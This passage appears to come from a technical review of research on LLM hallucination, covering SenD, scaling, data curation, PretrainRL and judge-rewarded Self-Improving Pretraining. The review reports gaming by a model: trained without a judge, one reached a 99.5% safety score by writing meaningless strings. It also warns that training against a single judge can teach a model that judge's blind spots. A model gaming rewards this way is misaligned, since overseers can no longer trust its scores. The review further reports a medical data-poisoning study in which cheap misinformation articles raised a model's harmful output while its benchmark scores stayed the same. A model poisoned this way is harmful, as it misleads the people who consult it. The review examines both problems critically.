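| Legal reasoning | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Programming prompts | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.40 → 0.69 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

They conclude that SenD doesn't degrade performance on other tasks, but the 22-point fall on MMLU in the medical row contradicts this. In the programming row, normal training ruined the model's HellaSwag score while SenD largely preserved it, and both versions dropped to guessing on MMLU. With swings this large in both directions, it is hard to separate SenD's general effects from accidents of a particular run. SenD lengthened training only modestly, with one pass through 2,000 examples taking 61 minutes instead of 55.

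The paper's summary reports an improvement in "test-time reliability" of up to 17%. That figure is the fall in token entropy from 0.95 to 0.79 in the first row of the table, so it measures confidence rather than accuracy. A model that first gave two dates of birth similar probabilities and then became certain of the wrong one would count as more reliable by this measure, because its entropy would have fallen. The earlier version of the paper claimed an improvement of up to 40%, which did refer to factual accuracy, but in a very weak model. Pythia 1B's FActScore rose from 0.05 to 0.07 on 100 test items.

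### Consistency is not truth

SenD targets confabulations, roughly in Farquhar and colleagues' sense of errors that change from one attempt to the next. If a model alternates between a right answer and several wrong ones, steadier training might make it give the right one consistently, but neither EigenScore nor the choice of features favours correct answers over wrong ones.

Errors that a model repeats consistently are common and hard to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 extra times and separated the errors that stayed the same every time from those that varied. Across nine models of different sizes, the varying errors became much rarer with size, but the repeated ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on disagreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.88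 on varying errors and 0.46 on repeated ones, slightly worse than chance. So if SenD turned some varying errors into repeated ones, users would see just as many falsehoods, and checking for disagreement, the standard way to catch them, would stop working.

EigenScore is also a weaker guide to errors than it first appeared. Researchers had often validated such detectors with ROUGE, which marks an answer as right if it shares enough words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated the tests with a language model as the judge, after checking that its judgments matched people's much more closely than ROUGE's did. On one set of questions, EigenScore's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.67 for a Mistral model and from 0.82 to 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. Answer length alone often predicted errors about as well as the sophisticated detectors.

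Making models steadier could still help. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B got wrong and asked them again in about ten other wordings. For 62% of these questions, at least one attempt produced the right answer. A method that made models give that answer every time would remove many falsehoods without teaching the models anything new.

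The same study comes closest to an independent test of SenD. Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 methods, including SenD and six others that also use some measure of uncertainty. On average, these seven methods corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged when another wording of the question would have produced the right answer, but only 4% when the model was wrong under every wording tested. (Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors confabulations, which is the reverse of how Mohammadzadeh and colleagues use the word.) An average over seven methods doesn't show how well SenD did by itself, but the pattern is what one would expect if such methods mostly help with facts that the model already has.

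Mohammadzadeh and colleagues did not test SenD in pretraining. For lack of computing power, they applied it only to finished base models, and they kept most of the layers frozen so that the models wouldn't forget too much. In the earlier version they used just 200 examples per dataset, or 2,000 for the medical one. They believe the method would work at any stage and might help larger models more. But early in pretraining nearly every feature is changing, partly because the model is still learning how to look up facts, as it did during the plateau in the biography experiment. Switching off the features that change fastest might slow that learning.

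## Do larger models and better training data reduce hallucination?

Developers usually try to make a model more factual by making it larger or improving its training data. Both add knowledge, but their effect on false statements is less consistent, because a model with more knowledge may also abstain less often.

### Larger models get more right, and sometimes more wrong

Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published results, lists SimpleQA results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes, but their names indicate their order by size. The first three columns are percentages of all questions, and the last two are calculated from them.

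| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong ÷ attempted | Wrong ÷ not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 74% | 35% |
| Mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54% | 33% |
| Full | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42% | 89% |

The full model got five times as many questions right as nano, but it also gave more wrong answers, because it hardly ever abstained. A larger share of its answers were correct, but when it lacked the right answer, it was much more likely than nano to give a wrong one.

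A comparison of three models from one company can't separate the effects of size and post-training. Jackson and colleagues compared many open models on AA-Omniscience and found that accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Two Nvidia models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, beat similar-sized and larger models on the benchmark's net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

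The number of wrong answers newer models give can also be calculated from the net score. The figures below are for the original 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, published the accuracies and net scores at different times in 2026, except for GPT-5's, which date from 2025. The last two columns are approximate for the newer models.

| Model | Right ÷ all | Wrong ÷ all | Wrong ÷ not answered correctly |
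|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Wrong answers fell by 18 points between the two Gemini versions, while right answers fell by one. If the newer model had abstained at random, it would have lost far more right answers. It seems to be better at detecting its likely errors, or to abstain more readily when it detects them, without having more knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 gave considerably more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also slightly more wrong ones.

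The benchmark's current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. Its scores aren't comparable with those from older editions because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it answers only about 12% of all questions wrong, but that is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

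Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, again measured as a share of the questions not answered correctly. LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. On the older questions, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, at 1%. Small models can therefore avoid falsehoods about as well as the largest ones, though they answer far fewer questions.

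Models that know the same amount can hallucinate at very different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which builds its questions from a database of facts, found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 59%, almost entirely because Llama declined to answer more often.

Whether a model abstains also depends on what its user asks for. SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of SimpleQA, has 1,000 questions, and a grading model marks each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. Google scores a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. The invented model from the earlier comparison that abstains when unsure would score 53%, and the one that always guesses would score 45%.

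Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a separate run of the same questions, reports the share of all questions answered correctly. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added a few sentences telling models that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Since then, its scores have measured how much models know and no longer show how models handle what they don't know. AA-Omniscience gives models the opposite instruction, that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, so the two benchmarks measure different behaviour.

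### Scale when the training facts are known

Commercial models of different sizes also differ in training data, so the effect of size is easier to see when researchers know what a model was trained on. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used software to find the people, places and things named in trivia questions and their answers. For each question, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned something from both the question and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

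Questions about popular subjects might just be easier, so Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the documents relevant to some questions and retrained a model without them. Its accuracy on those questions dropped. Larger models were better at answering questions about rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer them well.

Counting documents is a rough way to find out whether a model has seen a fact. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on a database of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They gave each model a subject and relation, and counted a hallucination when it produced an object that didn't match the database. They looked only at cases where the right answer appeared word for word in the training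 data, so missing facts couldn't explain the errors.

For a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. But reducing the hallucination rate to 5% of the training facts took a model about ten times larger than the usual rules recommend for that amount of data. It also took many passes over the data, whereas developers usually make only one or a few passes over most of a corpus. When the researchers added facts without enlarging the model, it hallucinated more, as the capacity theory would predict.

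Scale reduces errors about facts in the corpus, but it takes a lot of compute. Hron and colleagues also found that the remaining hallucinations were harder for a detector to spot in larger models. Their models had at most about 1.6 billion parameters and were trained only on facts, so the exact tenfold figure probably doesn't apply to chatbots.

### Removing false text

Since the cross-entropy loss doesn't distinguish true text from false, deleting false sentences should reduce the errors models learn from them. The best evidence comes from the reverse experiment, in which Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to The Pile, a large public training corpus, and trained models from scratch (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*).

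In one test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false articles about vaccines. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on this corpus produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the unaltered corpus. The attack needed about 2,000 articles, which cost around $5 to generate. These articles can make up a much larger share of the corpus's text about a single vaccine than of the corpus as a whole.

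The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, even though the misinformation had increased the false statements they made. A developer who looks only at benchmark accuracy could therefore miss both the damage and the benefit of repairing it.

The study doesn't show how much a realistic filter would help. If a corpus contained 100 times as much misinformation as the study's, a filter that caught 99% of it would still leave the amount that caused harm in the study. Broader filtering can improve a model in other ways. Marion, Üstün and colleagues reported in *When Less is More* (2023) that removing up to 70% of a pretraining corpus could improve test performance, though they tested general language ability rather than truthfulness.

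### Stating each fact in many ways

A model can reproduce a true sentence from its training data perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% when the training data had one biography per person, and 96.6% when it had five that were worded differently and had their sentences in varying order.

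Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models* that large pretrained models have similar trouble. They continued pretraining four models on short invented biographies, all in the same format, and then asked the models about each fact. The columns follow the order of the facts in the biographies, and each figure is the share of answers that were exactly correct.

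| Model | Birth date | Birth city | University | Major | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 99% | 12% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 100% | 51% | 89% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 91% | 20% | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 95% | 36% | 73% | 66% |

The person's name comes first, and the models learned the two facts nearest to it much better than the rest. When Gao and colleagues changed the order of the facts, accuracy again fell with distance from the name. (The low scores for universities partly reflect strict marking. If partly matching answers count, Llama 3 8B's score there rises from 0.20 to 0.55.)

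The likely reason is that a model has many other clues by the time it reaches the employer. If the text says that someone was born on 5 January in Melbourne and studied at the Sorbonne, the model can learn to predict "the British Museum" from those details and ignore the name. This works well on the training text but fails on a question that gives only the name. Gao and colleagues looked at which earlier words most influenced the prediction of the employer, and the name was hardly ever among them.

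Shuffling the sentences and rewording them make the other clues less dependable, so the model has to use the name. Gao and colleagues tried a cheaper way to break these associations, which was to delete words from the training text at random while protecting the useful ones. To find the useful words, they compared a large and a small model from the same family and ranked words by how much more attention the large one paid to them. The chance of deleting the word with rank r was

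p(r) = α(1 − e^(−βr)),

where α sets the highest possible chance and β sets how quickly the chance rises down the ranking. A word near the top, often part of the name, almost always stayed. This improved recall in both the large and the small models.

Rewording every rare fact on the web would be expensive and may not be necessary. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, some people ("celebrities") had several biographies and the rest had only one. Adding the celebrities' biographies to the training data raised accuracy on the others from 4.4% to 86.8%. Training on these biographies seems to have taught the model to store facts under a person's name, much as training on the warm-up group did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments.

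Biographies made from templates are very different from web text. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one as news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They also kept the structured lists of people, places and other details behind each event. They then continued training base models from the Llama 3 and Gemma families on a mix of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text.

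Plain lists of facts produced the smallest improvement on questions about the events, even though they had no padding, and the varied documents did better. The lists contained less text, though, so at a fixed 5% share the models saw each list more often, and some of the difference may come from overfitting. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also warn that some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the style of the fiction more than knowledge of particular facts.

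All of these experiments raised the number of facts that models could recall. Every answer in these tests was either right or wrong, so more right answers meant fewer wrong ones. None of the experiments measured whether the models became better at recognising what they didn't know.

### Mixing questions with documents

Models usually train on documents first and questions later, in post-training, but questions and answers can be mixed with the documents from the start. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of the two approaches that Allen-Zhu and Li made using biographies. Accuracy on people whose questions the model hadn't seen was 9.7% when questions about other people came after the biographies, and 88.6% when they were mixed in.

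To find out why, Zhang and colleagues taught three pretrained models, with 2.8 billion to 4 billion parameters, six facts about each of 10,000 invented people. The models trained on biographies of everyone and questions about half of them. One version of the experiment presented all the biographies before any questions, and the other shuffled the two together. Models trained on the shuffled data scored more than 38 points higher on questions about the other half of the people.

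Both versions had learned the biographies, so they differed in recall. A sentence such as "Barack Obama was born on" and a question such as "When was Barack Obama born?" each produce a pattern of activity in the model, which later layers use to compute the answer. If the two patterns are similar, the model can answer the question with the fact it learned from the sentence. For one of the six facts, the patterns were similar enough for 76% of the people in the biographies after mixed training, compared with 20% after training in two stages.

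Training on sentences and questions at the same time makes the two patterns more similar, because the same parameters have to reduce the loss on both formats. With two-stage training, the model first finds one way to store the facts and then a separate way to answer the questions it is trained on. After this training, the model's activity still contained the right fact when it read a sentence, but the model couldn't retrieve that fact when given a question.

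This is evidence for mixing during fine-tuning, and the earlier biography result extends it to small models trained from scratch. Like rewording, mixing gives the model more usable knowledge, but it doesn't train the model to decline questions if the model learns to answer every question in the mix.

### How common facts crowd out rare ones

Even a corpus of true, well-worded sentences can teach a model to give a wrong answer. The first person to walk in space was Alexei Leonov, and the first woman was Svetlana Savitskaya. Suppose a corpus mentions Leonov's record 100 times as often as Savitskaya's. A model that ignores the word "woman" will still predict the right name nearly every time, and ignoring it adds only about 0.06 to the model's average loss on these sentences. If the two records were mentioned equally often, ignoring the word would add 0.69. Training on the imbalanced corpus therefore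 gives the model little incentive to learn the distinction, so it may answer "Leonov" when someone asks about the first woman.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) calls this knowledge overshadowing and measures it by training models on artificial facts whose frequencies the researchers controlled. The rate of these errors rose linearly with the logarithm of how much more common the dominant fact was, so going from 10 to 100 times as common raised the rate about as much as going from 1 to 10 times. The rate also rose with the logarithm of model size.

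This result can be consistent with Hron and colleagues' finding that larger models hallucinated less, because the two experiments measured different things. Hron and colleagues averaged over all the facts in a database, most of which have no dominant competing answer, while the overshadowing experiments used pairs designed to be confused. A larger model could easily get more facts right overall and still be more likely to give a familiar but wrong answer when a question closely resembles a common one.

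### Pruning facts so that the rest fit

If common facts get too much training and the corpus holds more facts than the model can store, a developer can cut some facts from the corpus. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that an overloaded model memorizes fewer facts than it has room for, and that the shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare.

Their remedy uses only the training loss to choose which text to keep, so nobody has to label the facts beforehand. It limits the number of facts and evens out how often they appear. On partly artificial data, this raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity. They then trained a 110-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on Wikipedia text. When trained on the selected text, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with standard training, matching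 a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text.

The gain in facts from pruning is modest, even though the model matched one ten times larger. If a model that always answers knew 10 of 100 facts before pruning and 13 afterwards, its wrong answers would fall from 90 to 87. Ye and colleagues measured how many facts the model memorised, not how it responds to questions about facts they removed. Larger models can store more facts, so they may gain less from pruning.

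Removing facts from a corpus differs from removing text, because ten wordings of one fact take more space than one wording but may make the fact easier to recall. But not every kind of extra text helps. In experiments with family relations, Xu and colleagues found that adding facts a model could infer from others didn't necessarily make it better at telling true arbitrary facts from false ones.

### Can better data help with rare and absent facts?

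One objection is that cleaner data can't prevent errors about facts that the corpus mentions rarely or not at all. For rare facts, this is true of filtering. The biographies that Gao and colleagues used contained no errors to remove, and Llama 3 8B still got only 9% of the employers right. Filtering may even increase errors if it deletes, for example, the only two pages that mention someone's employer. Kandpal and colleagues saw accuracy drop when they deleted relevant documents.

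But filtering is only one way to improve data. Rewording, mixing and pruning all helped models recall facts from text that was already true, sometimes from a single biography. A fact's rarity therefore limits recall less than the objection suggests, provided the fact is in the corpus.

When a fact is missing from the training corpus, the only change to the corpus that supplies the right answer is to add that fact, and some questions have no answer to add. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests this case cleanly by asking models about concepts that don't exist. No training text could have supplied an answer, so the right response is always to say that the concept doesn't exist or to abstain. Among its six main models, Gemma 3 hallucinated on 73.3% of the questions, Mistral on 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 on 9.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%.

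None of these models had been trained on a true account of the invented concepts, so differences in coverage in the training data can't explain the tenfold gap. Some of the gap reflects general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. They often defined a concept that they would have correctly called non-existent if asked directly.

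## Does rewarding factual text during pretraining work?

Besides improving the data, a developer can change the training objective to favour true text over false text. Developers already do this in post-training, and two methods from 2026, PretrainRL and Self-Improving Pretraining, try to do it during pretraining. Both deliberately stop the model from matching the corpus, so the lower bound on hallucination that Kalai and Vempala proved for calibrated models doesn't rule them out.

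### Finding the popular wrong answers

PretrainRL tries to stop common facts from crowding out rare ones. In Liu and colleagues' example, a corpus mentions red shoes far more often than blue ones, so a model may answer "red" when asked about a pair that is blue. They call "blue" a low-probability truth and "red" a high-probability falsehood. Their method lowers the probability of "red", which should make room for "blue", and raises the probability of "blue". They call this "debiasing then learning", although the two adjustments are parts of a single loss.

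The developer has to identify the wrong answers before lowering their probability. PretrainRL finds them with beam search, a way of listing a model's most probable answers. The program keeps the 50 most probable first tokens of an answer. It then tries every possible next token after each of these, keeps the 50 most probable combinations, and repeats this until the answers are complete. The result is a ranked list of 50 candidates.

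For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the right answer, Yungay Province, came 29th on the list, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a latent memory of the fact. But provinces often share a name with their capital, so a model that knew nothing about Yungay could have listed "Yungay Province" as a guess.

Searching separately for wrong answers to every question would be slow, so the program pools the answers that the model favours for each type of question. For each question, it draws five at random from the top 20. For example, it pairs a question about an object's colour with five colours that the model tends to overuse. This requires a dataset that sorts its questions into meaningful types, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

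They also tried choosing the wrong answers by their frequency in the dataset, without using the model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then reached 24.8% accuracy, compared with 37.7% when the wrong answers were the ones it was most likely to give. This comparison is a little uncertain because the starting accuracies printed beside these figures match those given elsewhere for a different dataset.

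### Why PretrainRL needs two losses

PretrainRL lowers the wrong answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard post-training method. The usual alternative first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. DPO does both at once, with a loss computed on pairs of answers. For a true answer t and a false answer f, the loss is

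L_DPO = −ln σ(β[ln(p(t)/p₀(t)) − ln(p(f)/p₀(f))]).

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer and p₀ is its probability before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss reacts.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the true answer has changed relative to that of the false one. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.60 for "red" and 0.01 for "blue". All three outcomes below have the same loss because the ratio of the probability of "blue" to that of "red" has grown tenfold in each.

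| | p(red) | p(blue) | p(other colours) | DPO loss | −ln p(blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Only red falls | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 4.6 |
| Both fall | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| Red falls, blue rises | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 3.0 |

In the third row, the model has become less likely to give the right answer, and it now almost always names a different wrong colour. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many studies in which this happened in practice, with DPO driving the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers towards zero. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces the problem to pairs of answers that the model represents in similar ways. PretrainRL's pairs are probably of this kind, since the two answers in a pair are always both colours, both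 composers, or both cities.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that lowering the probability of a rejected answer mostly raises the probability of whatever was already most probable. Training against "red" could therefore just make "black" more likely. Drawing several wrong answers from the top 20 may reduce this problem, though Liu and colleagues don't test the number of wrong answers separately.

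The last column of the table is the ordinary next-token penalty on the true answer, and it does differ across the three outcomes. PretrainRL adds this penalty to the DPO loss so that the model can't reach a low loss by making both answers less likely. This combination is already known as RPO, and Liu and colleagues include a version of it among their comparison methods. PretrainRL mainly contributes its choice of wrong answers and its use of the loss to teach facts.

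They then removed each loss in turn. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly on PopQA, which covers mostly obscure people, places and works, and on a second set they drew from the Wikidata database.

| | PopQA, Qwen3-4B | PopQA, Qwen3-8B | Wikidata, Qwen3-4B | Wikidata, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO loss only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 38.5% |
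| Next-token loss only (continued training) | 30.0% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 31.5% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 46.2% | 47.6% |

Using both losses gave the best result in every column. On PopQA, DPO alone left the models worse than they started, as the shoe example suggests, and plain continued training produced about 70% of PretrainRL's gain. On the Wikidata questions, DPO alone helped considerably, and it helped the larger model more than continued training did. Those questions cover only six kinds of fact, including colour, shape and material, so there are few plausible answers and ruling out the model's favourites helps a lot.

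Llama3-8B's accuracy on PopQA fell from 23.7% to 13.4% after continued training alone, but rose to 50.2% after PretrainRL. Training a model on the right answers should not make it worse at giving them, so continued training probably went wrong, perhaps because of an unsuitable learning rate. If so, the 37-point gap between the two methods is a poor estimate of what DPO adds. The Qwen3 gaps of 8 and 10 points on PopQA are more believable estimates.

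### Accuracy on facts the model has just practised

All of these gains are for facts in the training data. Liu and colleagues describe no separate set of test questions. They count 12,518 questions in PopQA after removing duplicates and repeat the dataset three times to get about 38,000 training examples, so they must have trained on all of it. The models therefore trained on each question and its right answer three times before the test. Qwen3-4B then got 38% right and still answered the other 62% wrong, since the prompt asks for a short answer and doesn't offer the option of abstaining.

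This overlap is acceptable if the aim is to teach a model a particular list of facts. But it makes the paper's comparison with much larger commercial models on PopQA uninformative, because PretrainRL beat models that hadn't just practised the questions. It also leaves open whether PretrainRL reduces hallucination about anything that isn't on the list. It might, if the model learned to distrust popular answers in general, but a model could equally well swap one unfounded guess for another. Testing on held-out questions would settle this with little extra work.

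The "HR" column in the paper's results stands for hit ratio, not hallucination rate, so higher is better. It is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the 50 candidates from beam search. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, it rose from 31.6% to 66.4%.

Before training, the hit ratio was well above the accuracy (67.0% against 20.7% on the Wikidata questions). The gap may partly reflect facts the model had stored but failed to recall, but for many of these questions, such as those about colour, 50 guesses would include the right answer even if the model knew nothing about the object, because there are fewer than 50 common answers. Small models also seem to lack many facts. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. PretrainRL therefore probably taught the 4-billion-parameter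 model many new facts as well as helping it recall old ones.

Capacity seems to matter here too. Qwen3-14B improved from 19.4% to 63.4% on PopQA, much more than the smaller models did with the same training. On EntityQuestions, a bigger dataset, Qwen3-4B improved only from 16.4% to 28.2%.

Liu and colleagues report that PretrainRL causes no noticeable decline in other abilities. For Qwen3-4B, that is roughly true of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (52.4% before, 52.0% after), and the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 14.5% to 17.2%. But accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse, leaving the same model with 4.0% on BBH and 0.5% on school mathematics problems that it had mostly solved before. Scores that low suggest that the fine-tuned model no longer produced answers in a usable form, which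 makes fine-tuning an easy method to beat. None of these tests measures whether the model forgot facts that weren't on the list. That would be worth checking, because Zucchet and colleagues saw that kind of forgetting when they taught a trained model about new people.

### A judge that reads the model's own writing

Self-Improving Pretraining works on ordinary text and gets its reward from a stronger model, whereas PretrainRL needs a list of questions with known answers. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta describe Self-Improving Pretraining in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which they first released under that name in January 2026.

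Each training step begins by splitting a passage from the corpus into a prefix and the 128 tokens that follow it. The model reads the prefix and writes 16 continuations, each 128 tokens long. GPT-OSS-120B, an open, post-trained model from OpenAI, then judges them for factuality. The judge is given the prefix, the real continuation and one of the model's attempts. It reasons about whether the attempt contains anything false, then picks one of three labels: "no hallucination" (1 point), "possible hallucination" (0.5) or "definite hallucination" (0).

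Suppose the passage is about Marie Curie and the real continuation gives her birthplace as Warsaw. An attempt that gives Paris contradicts it and should earn nothing. An attempt that invents a plausible remark by one of her teachers would probably get half a point, because under the instructions minor invention counts as only a possible hallucination unless it contradicts something known.

The judge also compares the 16 attempts in pairs for overall quality, and each attempt's quality score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The program adds each attempt's two scores, selects a preferred and a rejected attempt, and updates the model with the DPO loss. The updated model then writes new attempts on new passages, so the rejected text always comes from the model's current mistakes. PretrainRL instead chooses its wrong answers in advance.

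The quality score keeps a model from being rewarded for nonsense. In their safety experiments, Tan and colleagues also trained a model on its own continuations without a judge. It scored 99.5% on safety because it had started to write meaningless strings of words and symbols. Such text makes no false claims either, so rewarding factuality alone might also train a model to produce it.

The judge's labels depend a good deal on how the developer words its instructions. Tan and colleagues tried several wordings on 200 passages, with GPT-4o as the judge. With the strictest wording and no reference text, the judge labelled 39.5% of the *real* continuations as definite hallucinations. With the wording they chose, it labelled only 2% of the real continuations that way, but 43% of a model's continuations. The model's figure rose to 62.5% when the judge could also see the real text. Some of that increase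 must be errors that the judge could not have caught alone, so access to the real text is a real advantage of training on a corpus. But some of it may be true statements that differ from the original.

### Results for a small model

Tan and colleagues took a pretrained Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters and trained it for 2,000 more steps on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web text. They did this once with the usual next-token loss and once with their method, Self-Improving Pretraining. The model's average factuality score was 42.3 before this training, 44.0 after training with the usual loss and 57.6 after Self-Improving Pretraining.

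| Test | Start | Ordinary continued training | Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama passages (judge's labels) | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore (judge's comparison) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval, questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one true option | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several true options | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |

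The original summary of the work reported a 36.2% relative improvement in factuality, from 42.3 to 57.6. This compares the method with the starting model, so some of the improvement comes from training for longer. Compared with the model trained for the same number of extra steps, the improvement is 13.6 points, or about 31%.

Neither percentage measures how much less often the model states falsehoods. On FActScore, a score of 50 means that the judge prefers the model's text as often as the starting model's, and the HaluEval scores appear to work the same way. A rise to 69.3 therefore means that the new text usually wins the comparison, though it could win by having just one fewer error in a paragraph full of them. The average combines these win rates with the judge's labels and multiple-choice scores, so it has no natural unit.

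The judge is a more serious problem. GPT-OSS-120B graded the model throughout training and then graded it again in every test except TruthfulQA. For the SlimPajama passages, even the instructions were the same. A model trained on 16 graded attempts per passage will learn what this judge accepts, including any errors it tends to miss. Successful training on the reward should therefore produce a large gain like the one in the first row, whether or not the text became much more accurate. People checking a sample of the continuations, or a judge from another model family with access to a search engine, would give much better evidence.

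TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which ask about common misconceptions, avoid this problem because nobody has to judge the answers. One version scores whether the model gives its highest probability to the single true option. The other measures how much of its probability goes to all the true options together. Compared with ordinary continued training, the model scored 6.2 points higher on the first version and 7.0 points higher on the second. These gains are modest but probably real. The model still chose a false option in 72% of the single-answer questions.

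### What the judge can and can't teach

The reward works by selecting among the model's own attempts. If the model sometimes writes "Warsaw" and sometimes "Paris", rewarding "Warsaw" can make it write that more often. But if the model hasn't learned someone's birth date, 16 random guesses include the right one only about 4% of the time, so there is usually no correct answer to reinforce. An attempt that mentions no date would then get the best grade. This kind of training should therefore improve recall and discourage guessing, but add few facts.

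The other scores fit that expectation but can't confirm it. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 26.4% to 27.9%, where random guessing gives 25%, so the model's academic knowledge hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, rose from 64.6% to 70.3%. Tan and colleagues did not measure how many specific claims the models made per continuation. If that number fell, part of the improvement in factuality came from vaguer writing rather than greater knowledge.

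The benefit also depended on the number of attempts per passage. With two, TruthfulQA's single-answer score was 22.9, barely above the starting model's. It rose to 24.7 with eight and 27.7 with 16. On FActScore, most of the gain came between four attempts (54.3) and eight (68.4). HaluEval scores were slightly lower with 16 attempts than with eight. Tan and colleagues expect further gains beyond 16 but stopped there because of the computation required.

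This judging requires a lot of computation. Comparing 16 attempts in pairs takes 120 comparisons, on top of 16 factuality grades. With 256 passages per step, the judge makes about 35,000 decisions at each step and about 70 million over the run. The judge is also roughly 86 times the size of the model being trained. Next-token training needs no judge because its feedback comes directly from the text. Tan and colleagues used 64 GPUs for these 2,000 steps, and a full pretraining run has far more steps.

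Tan and colleagues tried a shortcut, comparing each attempt only with the original text. With eight attempts, this cuts the comparisons from 28 to 8. Average factuality fell only slightly, from 56.9 to 55.7, but the trained model won only 64% of quality comparisons against the starting model, down from 83%. A developer who cared mainly about factuality might accept that trade. Tan and colleagues regard faster judging as an open problem. They concede that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, but argue that it will become worthwhile as computing power grows and developers run out of new text.

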